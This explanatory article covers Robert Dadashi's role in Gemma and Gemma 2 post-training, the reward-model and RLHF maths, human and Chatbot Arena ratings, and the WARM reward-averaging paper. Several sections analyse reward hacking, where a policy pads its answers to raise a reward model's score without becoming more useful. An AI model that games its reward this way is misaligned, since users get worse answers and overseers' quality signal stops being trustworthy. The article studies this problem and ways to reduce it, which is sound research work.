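# Robert Dadashi's contributions to the post-training of Gemma and Gemma 2

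## Dadashi's role in Gemma and the stages of post-training

Robert Dadashi is a research scientist in the Paris team of Google DeepMind. He works on the post-training of Gemma, a family of language models whose parameters Google publishes so that anyone can download the models, run them on their own machines and train them further. Post-training turns a pre-trained language model into an assistant that follows instructions. The first Gemma models came out in 2024 with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 followed later that year with 2, 9 and 27 billion.

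### His own account and the printed credits

Most of what is public about Dadashi's career comes from one short web page, *Robert Dadashi's Homepage*. He writes there that he led fundamental research from 2019 to 2022 in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. He lists four subjects: distributional reinforcement learning (predicting the whole spread of future rewards instead of their average), imitation learning (copying demonstrations), offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed record of past behaviour) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In late 2022 and early 2023 he built the RLHF layer of the first version of Bard, Google's chatbot, which is now the Gemini app. By his account, he has led the post-training of Gemma since late 2023, including Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 3n. In early 2025 he also led the post-training of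 Gemini Nano v3, a small model that runs on Google's Pixel 10 phone.

The credits in the Gemma reports confirm that Dadashi had a senior role in the project but do not show what he worked on. He is one of twelve core contributors in the revised version of *Gemma* (2024), which covers the 1.1 models. In *Gemma 2* (2024) he is one of three technical leads, with Kathleen Kenealy and Alek Andreev, under the overall lead, Armand Joulin. He is a technical lead again in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has only alphabetical lists of contributors. His colleague Léonard Hussenot is credited in all four reports.

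| Report | Dadashi | Hussenot | Technical leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma* | core contributor | core contributor | Andreev, Kenealy |
| *Gemma 2* | technical lead | core contributor | Kenealy, Dadashi, Andreev |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | technical lead | technical lead | Andreev, Hardin, Dadashi, Hussenot |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | core contributor | core contributor | none |

None of these reports credits post-training to a named person, so the only source for the claim that Dadashi led it is his own page. The claim is plausible because he was in a position to know, his title in the credits became more senior between the first report and the second, and he co-wrote the papers on WARM, WARP and BOND, which the Gemma 3 report cites as the basis of its reinforcement learning. Even if he led the work, he did not do it alone. The Gemma 2 report lists 28 core contributors besides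 its leads, and several of them co-wrote the same papers.

Who leads the team today is less clear. In June 2026, Hussenot's own page included the sentence "I lead the Gemma post-training team". In March 2026, Dadashi's page also described him, in the present tense, as leading that work. Neither page is dated, and a search found no announcement about the current lead. Hussenot's sentence is about the present, and he doesn't claim to have led the work on Gemma 1 or Gemma 2.

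Dadashi's homepage has nothing about AI risk, and a few general web searches turned up no talk, interview or post by him on the subject. He may have written about it on his X account, which is linked from LLMpeople's *Robert Dadashi*.

### Learning from examples

A pre-trained model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma learned this from 6 trillion tokens of web documents, mathematics and code. Such a model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it responds to a prompt by continuing the text. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

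Post-training first changes the form of a model's response. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A bare continuation would be a name followed by whatever text tends to come next. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B answers in a full sentence that George W. Bush was president and adds the dates of his two terms. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists the core steps as instruction tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning, which is also the order in the first two Gemma reports.

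Instruction tuning here means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. People write some of the examples, and a stronger model can write others. For a prompt $x$ and an example response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing responses. If the policy gives the next token of the example a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 100% nothing. This is imitation learning, one of Dadashi's earlier subjects, and the Gemma 2 report uses that field's own term for it, "behavioral cloning".

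SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of the example response, including any errors, and does not reward a different response that would have served the user just as well. It also cannot express that one response is somewhat better than another, so developers need a different kind of data for that.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a rater's judgement of which response is better. Raters usually find it easier to compare two responses than to grade each one. Two raters may disagree about whether an email deserves a six or an eight and still agree on which of two drafts is better.

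The pairs serve to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. It is typically a language model whose last layer produces a single number in place of the next token. Since the raters supplied no scores, only choices, something has to connect the two. The Gemma team used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

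$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first response. Equal scores imply 50%, and a gap of 3 implies about 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to predict the raters' choices as well as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the scores are again 2 and 1 and the rater preferred the first response, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the rater preferred the second, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as strongly. Judgements that the formula considered unlikely therefore change the scores more, which helps when they correct the model but does harm when the rater made a mistake.

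The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a higher score on one prompt than on another need not mean a better response. The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough to account for raters' preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as a mixed group of people easily can, no set of scores will reproduce their choices. The reward model's scores are then a compromise that may match none of the raters particularly well.

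### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a person to judge each new response. In RLHF, the policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. These steps then repeat with the updated policy. Unlike in SFT, the policy learns from its own responses, and it can eventually produce better responses than any in the example data.

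It can also wander off. The reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores become guesses once the policy produces text unlike anything in that set. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a term in the objective that charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, called the anchor. The anchor is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The policy then maximises expected reward minus beta times KL:

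$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{anchor}})$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the anchor. This is the textbook form of the objective. The post-training sections of the Gemma and Gemma 2 reports contain no formula for it, so how closely Gemma followed this form is not public.

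To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the anchor produces each half the time, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1.

| Chance of the response with score 2 | Expected reward | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the anchor) | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.93 |

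At β = 1 the best policy is in the middle row. Always picking the favoured response earns more reward, but the added penalty exceeds the added reward, so the result is worse than not training at all. At β = 0.1 the penalty has little effect, and the best policy picks the favoured response more than 99.9% of the time. In general, the best policy multiplies the anchor's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that the anchor would almost never write therefore needs a very high reward to become common.

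### Reward hacking

The reward model approximates human judgement, and the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score. Reward hacking is raising that score without improving the response by human judgement. Suppose raters tended to pick the longer of two responses because the longer ones in the data happened to be more thorough. The reward model may then learn to reward length itself. A policy that pads its responses with restatements will score increasingly well as its responses become less useful. The training signal doesn't reveal the problem because that signal is the score itself.

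The KL penalty limits the damage, but only by limiting every change to the policy, whether or not the change is an improvement. In the toy case, suppose the response with score 2 is padding and the response with score 1 is the better answer. At β = 1, training raises the probability that the policy chooses the padding from 50% to 73%. At β = 10, the probability rises only to about 52%, but the same β would also remove nearly all of the gain on prompts where the reward model is right.

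Detecting reward hacking requires a judge other than the reward model. The Gemma report mentions the problem and describes one such check, in which a large, capable model compared the policy's responses with those of a baseline. The team used the results to tune the training. This helps to the extent that the two judges have different biases. If both favour long responses, the comparison won't reveal that the policy is padding its answers.

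A more direct approach is to build a reward model that is harder to exploit. One could train several and average their scores, in the hope that a trick that works on one will fail on the others. The drawback is the extra computation, because every model must score each of the many responses used in training.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging, also called model merging, gets around that cost by combining the parameters of several trained models into one model of the same size. For models with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, the simplest version is

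$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i$$

If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other, it is 0.3 in the merged model. Running the merged model takes no more compute than running any one of the originals, however many were merged.

Neural networks are not linear, so averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their outputs. Averaging generally fails badly when the networks were trained from separate random starts. The same feature may sit in unit 5 of one network and unit 80 of the other, so averaging unit 5 with unit 5 blends two unrelated things. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model usually stay close to that starting point, so their units still correspond, and points between them in parameter space often perform as well as the models themselves or better. This is an empirical finding with no guarantee behind it. It can fail if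 the fine-tuning runs go on too long or diverge too far, so a team that merges models has to test the result.

Developers can average models at several points in post-training. The Gemma 2 team averaged models from runs of its pipeline with different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. WARM averages reward models to counter reward hacking, and WARP averages policies.

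## How Gemma 1.0, 1.1 and 2 were fine-tuned and how people rated them

The first Gemma models were trained with SFT and then RLHF, both using only English text. Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2 kept this order, but Gemma 1.1 used a new learning algorithm, and Gemma 2 used new data and a much larger reward model.

### The Gemma 1.0 recipe

People wrote some of the SFT examples and models generated the rest. *Gemma* doesn't give the number of examples or the share of each kind. To choose between candidate mixtures, the team gave the same held-out prompts to a test model and a baseline model, shuffled each pair of responses to hide which model wrote which, and asked a larger model which response was better. Separate sets of prompts covered abilities such as instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. The larger model reasoned step by step and used rubrics and written principles meant to bring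 its judgments closer to human preferences. *Gemma* doesn't report how often those judgments matched people's, so the larger model's biases may have shaped Gemma to some degree before the team used any human preference data.

The team then removed synthetic examples that contained personal information, toxic text or mistaken statements about the model's identity, along with duplicates. Without the identity filter, a model trained on another model's responses can learn to introduce itself by the wrong name. The team also included examples in which the response attributes information to the prompt, hedges, or declines to answer. If every example response is confident, the model learns to sound confident about things it doesn't know. According to the report, these examples improved factuality without worsening other measures, though it includes no figures.

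Each training conversation also contained special tokens that mark whose turn it is and where the turn ends. Prompts without these tokens are unlike the fine-tuning data, so the model's responses to them will probably be worse.

### REINFORCE

According to the first version of the Gemma report, the RLHF stage used a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, with a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model.

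REINFORCE deals with an awkward feature of RLHF. The reward model scores a finished response, and the policy produced that response by drawing tokens at random, so there is no smooth path from the score back to the parameters. The algorithm gets around this with an identity for the gradient of the expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

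Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $b$ is a baseline, often the average score of responses to the prompt. The algorithm subtracts the baseline from the reward model's score. If the result is positive, the update makes that response more probable, and if it is negative, less probable.

The identity holds for any baseline that does not depend on the response, including zero, but a good baseline makes training much less noisy. Suppose again that a prompt has two possible responses, which score 2 and 1, and the policy picks each half the time. One parameter $\theta$ controls the choice, and the probability of the better response is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ with $\theta = 0$. Without a baseline, drawing the better response raises $\theta$ by 1. Drawing the worse one lowers it by 0.5, because the update reinforces any response with a positive score. The average change is +0.25, which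 is correct, but half of the updates go the wrong way. With a baseline of 1.5, both draws raise $\theta$ by 0.25.

One way to apply the KL penalty is to subtract $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{anchor}})$ from each score. Suppose β = 1 and the policy has reached a 73% chance of the better response. The deduction is 0.38 for the better response and −0.62 for the worse one, which is negative because the policy picks that response less often than the anchor does. Both adjusted scores come to 1.62, so training favors neither response and the policy stays at 73%, the best value for this example.

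### Gemma 1.1 and the ratings against Mistral

In the revised report, the team replaced this description with a mention of a "novel reinforcement learning" algorithm, without giving its name or formula. The algorithm may have been BOND. According to the model card for the smaller model, *gemma-1.1-2b-it*, a new RLHF method led to substantial gains in quality, coding, factuality, instruction following and multi-turn conversation.

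In the revised report, human raters compared each Gemma model's responses with those of Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open model of similar size from the French company Mistral. About 1,000 held-out prompts tested instruction following, including creative writing and coding, and about 400 tested basic safety.

| Model | Win rate on instructions | 95% interval | Win rate on safety | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
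| Gemma 1.0 2B | 41.6% | 39.5–43.7% | 56.5% | 54.4–58.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 45.0% | 43.1–46.9% | 60.1% | 57.3–62.8% |
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 51.7% | 49.6–53.8% | 58.0% | 55.9–60.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.2% | 59.3–63.0% | 63.5% | 60.7–66.1% |

The reported win rates count a tie as half a win. On the instruction prompts, the 1.1 7B model won 52.2% of comparisons, tied 18.1% and lost 29.8%, which gives a win rate of 61.2% (52.2 + 18.1/2). The 1.0 model won 42.5%, tied 18.4% and lost 39.1%. The share of ties hardly changed, so the improvement came from losses becoming wins. On the safety prompts, wins rose by 8.6 points while losses fell by only 2.3, so most of the gain came from ties.

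Before the update, the 7B model was about level with Mistral's at following instructions, since the interval for its win rate includes 50%. Interconnects had given a more favorable description at the launch, saying Gemma was "pretty steadily surpassing Mistral 7B". The report doesn't compare Gemma 1.0 and 1.1 directly, but if the Bradley-Terry formula holds here, their win rates of 51.7% and 61.2% against the same opponent imply that Gemma 1.1 would beat Gemma 1.0 about 60% of the time.

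The intervals for the 7B model don't overlap on either set of prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the intervals may be slightly too narrow. About 1,000 single judgements would give an interval of roughly ±2.7 points for the 1.1 model on instructions, but the reported interval is about ±1.9. Raters probably judged many prompts more than once, and two ratings of the same pair of responses provide less information than ratings of two different pairs.

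These figures come closer than any others to isolating the effect of post-training. The model card describes 1.1 as an update to the instruction-tuned release and lists the same pre-trained models as its base. (There is a small doubt about the 2B model, for which the first report gives 2 trillion pre-training tokens and the revised one 3 trillion. This may simply be a correction.)

These ratings do not isolate the effect of the new RL algorithm, because Google also fixed a bug in multi-turn conversations for 1.1 and stopped the models from always opening with "Sure,". The bug would matter little if the rating prompts were single-turn, but the report doesn't specify whether they were. The stock opening would appear in every response, and raters may well have held it against the older model. It is also unclear whether the SFT examples or the reward model changed between the releases. The ratings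 suggest that the revised post-training recipe, which included a new RL algorithm, produced a model that people clearly preferred.

Scores on automated safety tests changed less consistently than the human ratings. BBQ is a set of questions about social groups, each with an accompanying text. Some questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't answer them, and the correct response is to say so. The 7B model's score on these fell from 92.5 to 86.1, while its score on the questions that the text does answer rose from 72.0 to 85.1. One explanation is that the updated model gives a definite answer more often, which would lower the first score and raise the second.

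### How Gemma 2 learned from a teacher

For *Gemma 2*, the team added more internal and public data to the Gemma 1.1 data. A larger teacher model, which the *Gemma 2* report does not name, wrote most of the responses.

A well-known weakness of SFT on a teacher's responses is that the student learns to predict the next token only in text the teacher wrote, while in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. A small error early in a response can leave the student continuing text unlike any in its training data.

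The Gemma 2 team therefore also distilled from the teacher on the student's own samples, a technique for which the report cites Agarwal and colleagues (2024). It is usually called on-policy distillation, and a training step looks like this:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The teacher reads that response and, at every position, computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
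3. The update moves the student's probabilities at each position closer to the teacher's.
4. The student writes new responses with its updated parameters, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, training lowers

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, $y_{<t}$ the student's text before position $t$, and $D$ a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. KL divergence is a common choice, though the Gemma 2 report doesn't specify one. Suppose only two continuations are plausible at some position, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10% while the student gives each 50%. The KL divergence from teacher to student is 0.37. If an update brings the student to 80% and 20%, it falls to 0.04.

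Suppose the student makes an arithmetic slip halfway through a solution. Although the teacher didn't write the slip, it can still assign a high probability to a correction as the next words, and the student learns to recover. The training signal is also much denser than a reward, because the teacher gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary at every position, while a reward model gives one number for the whole response. However, the method only trains the student to match the teacher and doesn't reward it for doing better.

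The team then ran RLHF on the same prompts it had used for SFT, with an algorithm similar to Gemma 1.1's. The new reward model was about ten times the size of the policy and oriented more toward multi-turn conversation. A larger reward model is presumably harder to exploit, since it can assess content where a small one might rely on surface features such as length, but the report includes no experiment on this. It is also unclear from the report whether each Gemma 2 model had its own reward model. If so, the one for the 27B policy would have had about 270 billion parameters. After RLHF, the team merged models by averaging their weights.

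### Human ratings of Gemma 2

To test conversation, the team wrote 500 held-out scenarios, each a sequence of requests for help with tasks such as brainstorming, making a plan or learning about something new. Raters acted out the scenarios with each model, in conversations that averaged 8.4 turns. They then graded each conversation from 1 to 5 for their satisfaction and for whether it had achieved its goal.

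Two further studies used single prompts. In one, raters checked whether a response followed every instruction in the prompt. In the other, they compared responses to safety prompts with responses from the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Model | Satisfaction | Goal achieved | Followed all instructions | Safety win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 3.32 | 3.36 | 24.3% | 42.8% |
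| Gemma 2 2B | 3.64 | 3.88 | 26.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.04 | 4.08 | 34.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.20 | 4.24 | 37.7% | 55.0% |

Gemma 2's 9B model did better than the old 7B model in every column, but this is weak evidence about post-training in particular, because the 9B model also started from a much better base. Google had pre-trained it on 8 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion, and had used distillation from a larger model instead of ordinary next-token prediction. In a test on a 2B model, distillation alone raised the average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7.

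The 2B row is more informative because the 2B model of Gemma 2 was clearly weaker than the first 7B model before fine-tuning, averaging 50.0 against 62.4 on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Yet raters were more satisfied with the fine-tuned 2B model than with Gemma 1.1 7B. A stronger base model is an unlikely explanation, so the new post-training probably accounts for much of the difference. The advantage is mostly in conversation, where the new reward model was supposed to help. The two models are too close to separate on following all instructions, at 24.3% ± 1.9 and 26.5% ± 1.8.

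These results don't show which part of the new post-training mattered. The report's ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time) cover distillation in pre-training, the architecture and the formatting of test questions, but not the reward model, on-policy distillation or merging.

In the safety column, a win rate above 50% means that raters preferred Gemma 2's responses to GPT-4o's on prompts chosen to test safety. This is not evidence that a 2B model was the better assistant overall. A model can do well on such prompts by declining more often, and the report doesn't include refusal rates alongside the ratings.

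The team also compared each model before and after post-training on standard benchmarks, which keeps the base model the same. The 9B model went from 71.3 to 72.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 52.4 to 59.2 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The team conjectured that fine-tuned models are better at understanding formatted questions. If so, part of even this modest gain comes from better handling of the question format.

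### Chatbot Arena

Gemma 2 got most of its attention in 2024 for its scores on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site's organisers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which the Gemma team also used to train reward models. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one of winning a vote.

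| Model | Arena rating in the Gemma 2 report |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1286 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1218 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1206 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1187 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1186 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1151 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1126 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 1116 |

Gemma 2 27B was rated 12 points higher than Llama 3 70B, a Meta model more than twice its size. That gap corresponds to winning about 52% of votes. The 9B model led Llama 3 8B, its closest rival in size, by 36 points, which corresponds to about 55%. By March 2025, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Gemma 2 27B had dropped to 59th place, though its rating was almost unchanged at 1220, and Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338.

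The 2024 scores should be treated with caution because Gemma 2's training data included prompts from LMSYS-chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from websites run by the Arena's organisers. The team used the prompts without the answers, probably in both SFT and RLHF, since RLHF reused the SFT prompts. Nils Durner questioned the model's benchmark results for this reason in the blog post *Gemma-2: Impressive or Just Well-Dressed?*. Durner's figure of 1 million prompts matches the size of the dataset, but the report doesn't include the number left after filtering.

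The best evidence on how much such data can help comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They fine-tuned the same 7B model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix, and kept everything else equal. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, the two versions trained on Arena data scored 64.4 and 65.9, slightly below the 66.5 of the version trained without it.

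LMArena, which runs the site, disputed what this result shows. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, without human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Chatbot Arena itself. This objection is correct and important. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training a model to do better on one will improve its results equally on the other. Still, the objection concerns the size of the effect and gives no reason to think that training on Arena users' prompts is useless for pleasing those users.

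Gemma 2's case also differs from the experiment because its Arena prompts dated from 2023. The questions people ask on the site change, so the effect was probably smaller. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month, which favours developers with fresh data over those with an old public dataset. They also found that English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. But they warn that developers can benefit from generating synthetic data close to the Arena's own, and new teacher responses to old Arena prompts are similar to such data.

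*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* argues that training on the test task distorts a ranking only if some developers can do it much more than others. LMSYS-chat-1M was public, so Google's competitors could have used it too. But even if the comparison is fair, a model's rating can reflect training on one site's prompts as well as general quality.

The 12-point lead over Llama 3 70B is too small to support a strong conclusion under these conditions. The 9B model's larger lead is more reliable, and Gemma 2 also clearly improved on Gemma 1.1 in the 500-scenario study, which the team ran separately from the Arena. The team has not published a direct measurement of the Arena prompts' effect, which would have required training a second Gemma 2 without them and entering both versions on the site.

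## WARM: experiments on averaging reward models

The Gemma ratings compare finished models that differ in several ways at once, so evidence of what a single technique contributed has to come from the controlled experiments in Dadashi's three research papers. The earliest, *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024), proposed averaging the parameters of several reward models and training the policy against the averaged model. Dadashi is the fourth of seven authors. Ramé's slides on *WARM* describe Ramé as a student researcher supervised by Johan Ferret and his team, and present the project as an application of findings from Ramé's PhD.

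The method addresses two weaknesses of reward models. Scores become less accurate as RLHF moves the policy away from the responses in the preference data, and they can become more extreme, which pushes the policy further away. The preference labels are also noisy, so a reward model that fits every label learns the mistakes too. Tired or confused raters rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points or politeness. The raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

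### The procedure

1. Take one pre-trained model and fine-tune it on example responses. Add a final layer that produces a score, and train that layer alone before changing the rest.
2. Train M reward models from this starting point on the same preference pairs. Each run sees the pairs in a different order and uses slightly different hyperparameters. The team varied the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) between 5% and 10%.
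3. To make the models more varied, start some runs from earlier points in the SFT run. The team used the models as they stood after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps.
4. Average the parameters of the M finished models, and use the result as the reward model in RLHF.

Averaging helps only if the runs differ. The team also tried averaging two checkpoints from a single run, which saves training time, but the gain was smaller because late checkpoints were too similar to each other and early ones were less accurate.

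If the runs differ too much, however, averaging stops working. It relies on a property called linear mode connectivity. Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the parameters of two reward models, and let Acc be the share of preference pairs that a model ranks correctly. The property holds if, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\,\phi_1 + \lambda\,\phi_2\big) \ \geq\ (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

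Under linear mode connectivity, if two models rank 76.0% and 76.4% of pairs correctly, a model with the average of their weights must rank at least 76.2% correctly. Without this property, the averaged model could be much less accurate than either one. Shared pre-training appears to be essential, since the property fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

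Ramé and colleagues confirmed the property on summaries from models that had not contributed to the training data. The gains were small, since all the accuracies they plotted for pairs of models were within about one percentage point of each other. The conference version of *WARM* reports that the property also held on Anthropic's datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

### Averaging parameters or averaging scores

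The older approach, called an ensemble, averages the scores of M separate reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that one reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma takes up 9.34 GB, and ten take up about 90 GB. It also describes an ensemble that needs less storage because ten scoring layers share one frozen model, but these can differ only in their last layer. WARM lets the whole model vary and still ends with a single model. It doesn't save any training, since it requires fine-tuning all M models first.

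When the models' parameters are close together, averaging them gives nearly the same scores as averaging the models' outputs, because a smooth function is almost a straight line over a short distance. Ramé and colleagues argue that the small remaining difference favours WARM when labels are wrong.

Their argument uses a simplified reward model with two layers. The first layer detects features of a response, and the second turns them into a score. Suppose one of two models has learned to rely on some quirk of the training data and the other hasn't. In an ensemble, the quirk counts fully in one score and not at all in the other, so it keeps half its weight. In the merged model, the detector has half its strength and so does the connection from the detector to the score, which leaves the quirk a quarter of its weight. With very many models, the scores approach

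$$r_{\text{ensemble}} \approx y \sum_j p_j\, |z_j|^2 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{merged}} \approx y \sum_j p_j^2\, |z_j|^2$$

where $y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1), $|z_j|^2$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability that a run learns it. A feature that 90% of runs learn has nine times the weight of one that 10% learn in the ensemble, but 81 times the weight in the merged model. Wrong labels follow no common pattern, so each run tends to memorise them through features of its own, and those are the features that merging suppresses.

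The derivation assumes that features are independent and that each run learns a feature completely or not at all. Neither assumption holds for real language models, so the derivation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

To test the prediction, the team swapped 25% of the training labels. A merge of two models agreed with the swapped labels less often than an ensemble of the same two, and ranked new summaries more accurately. But the effect was modest. In the paper's main example, training on the swapped labels lowered accuracy on new summaries from about 76% to about 71%, and merging recovered less than one point of the difference. The merged model still agreed with roughly 45% of the swapped labels, while a model that had memorised none of them would agree with about 23%, judging by an accuracy of about 77% on held-out pairs. Merging more than two models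 may help more.

### The summarisation experiments

All the main experiments used one task, summarising Reddit posts, and models from Google's PaLM family. The paper identifies the models by size label and doesn't give parameter counts.

| Part of the experiment | What the team used |
|---|---|
| Posts | 123,000, with about 5% held out |
| Summaries for training the reward models | written by variants of OpenAI's GPT-3 |
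| Preference labels | generated by PaLM-L, a large model prompted to imitate human raters |
| Reward models | ten PaLM-XXS models |
| Policy in RLHF | PaLM-XS |
| Judges | the PaLM-L labeller, and a separate PaLM-XS "control" reward model |

The team ranked the ten reward models by their accuracy on 92,000 further pairs and merged the best two, the best six or all ten. Some of the summaries in those pairs came from models already trained with RLHF, so the pairs were a good indication of how well a reward model would work with a changed policy. A developer without such data would find it harder to choose which models to merge.

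The first test was best-of-N sampling, which requires no training of the policy. A model writes N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. With N up to 1,000, the summaries WARM chose beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. No other selection method won more than half of its comparisons against a merge of six reward models, whether the labels were clean or 25% of them were swapped. Best-of-N is a mild test of reward hacking, though, because it can only choose among responses that the SFT model already writes. Its KL divergence from that model is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000.

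In the RLHF runs, the KL divergence reached several hundred, and reward hacking was clear. The control reward rose at first and then collapsed. With WARM, it peaked higher and collapsed later. An ensemble of two models did worse than a merge of the same two. Training a policy with a larger ensemble would have taken too much compute, so the paper doesn't show how a merge of six compares with an ensemble of six. Merging all ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four were less accurate.

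### The 79.4% win rate

In the paper's best-known result, a policy trained with WARM had a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained with a single reward model. The WARM policy was trained for 3,500 steps with six merged reward models, and the other for 3,000 steps with the most accurate of the ten individual reward models. The reward models were all trained on clean labels. PaLM-L judged the comparisons and had also generated the training labels.

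PaLM-L is a sensible judge for measuring reward hacking because the reward models were imitating it, so a policy that merely exploits their errors should lose when PaLM-L judges. But any bias in PaLM-L, such as a preference for long summaries, then counts as quality. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of labeller performed about as well as human raters, but no people judged the summaries in their own experiments.

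The comparison may also overstate WARM's advantage somewhat, because it uses the 3,500-step policy, which had the highest win rate against the SFT model of any policy in the experiment. The main experiments with clean labels also used the same KL coefficient, 0.003, for every method, although the paper found that a single reward model needs a stronger KL penalty than WARM does. A policy trained with one reward model and a better-suited penalty might have lost by less. The result is good evidence that WARM reduced reward hacking on this task, but the 79.4% figure shouldn't be expected to carry over to a general assistant such as Gemma.

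### Errors that all the reward models share

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. In the two-layer example, a feature that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full weight, since $1^2 = 1$. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give length as an example. If each reward model scores summaries mostly by length, the merged model will probably do so too.

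The shared starting point makes such errors more likely. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and on Gemma and traces differences in the values they favour to the pre-trained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same preference data. An ensemble could combine a Llama-based model with a Gemma-based one, and their biases might partly cancel. WARM can't combine the two because its models must have the same architecture and pre-training.

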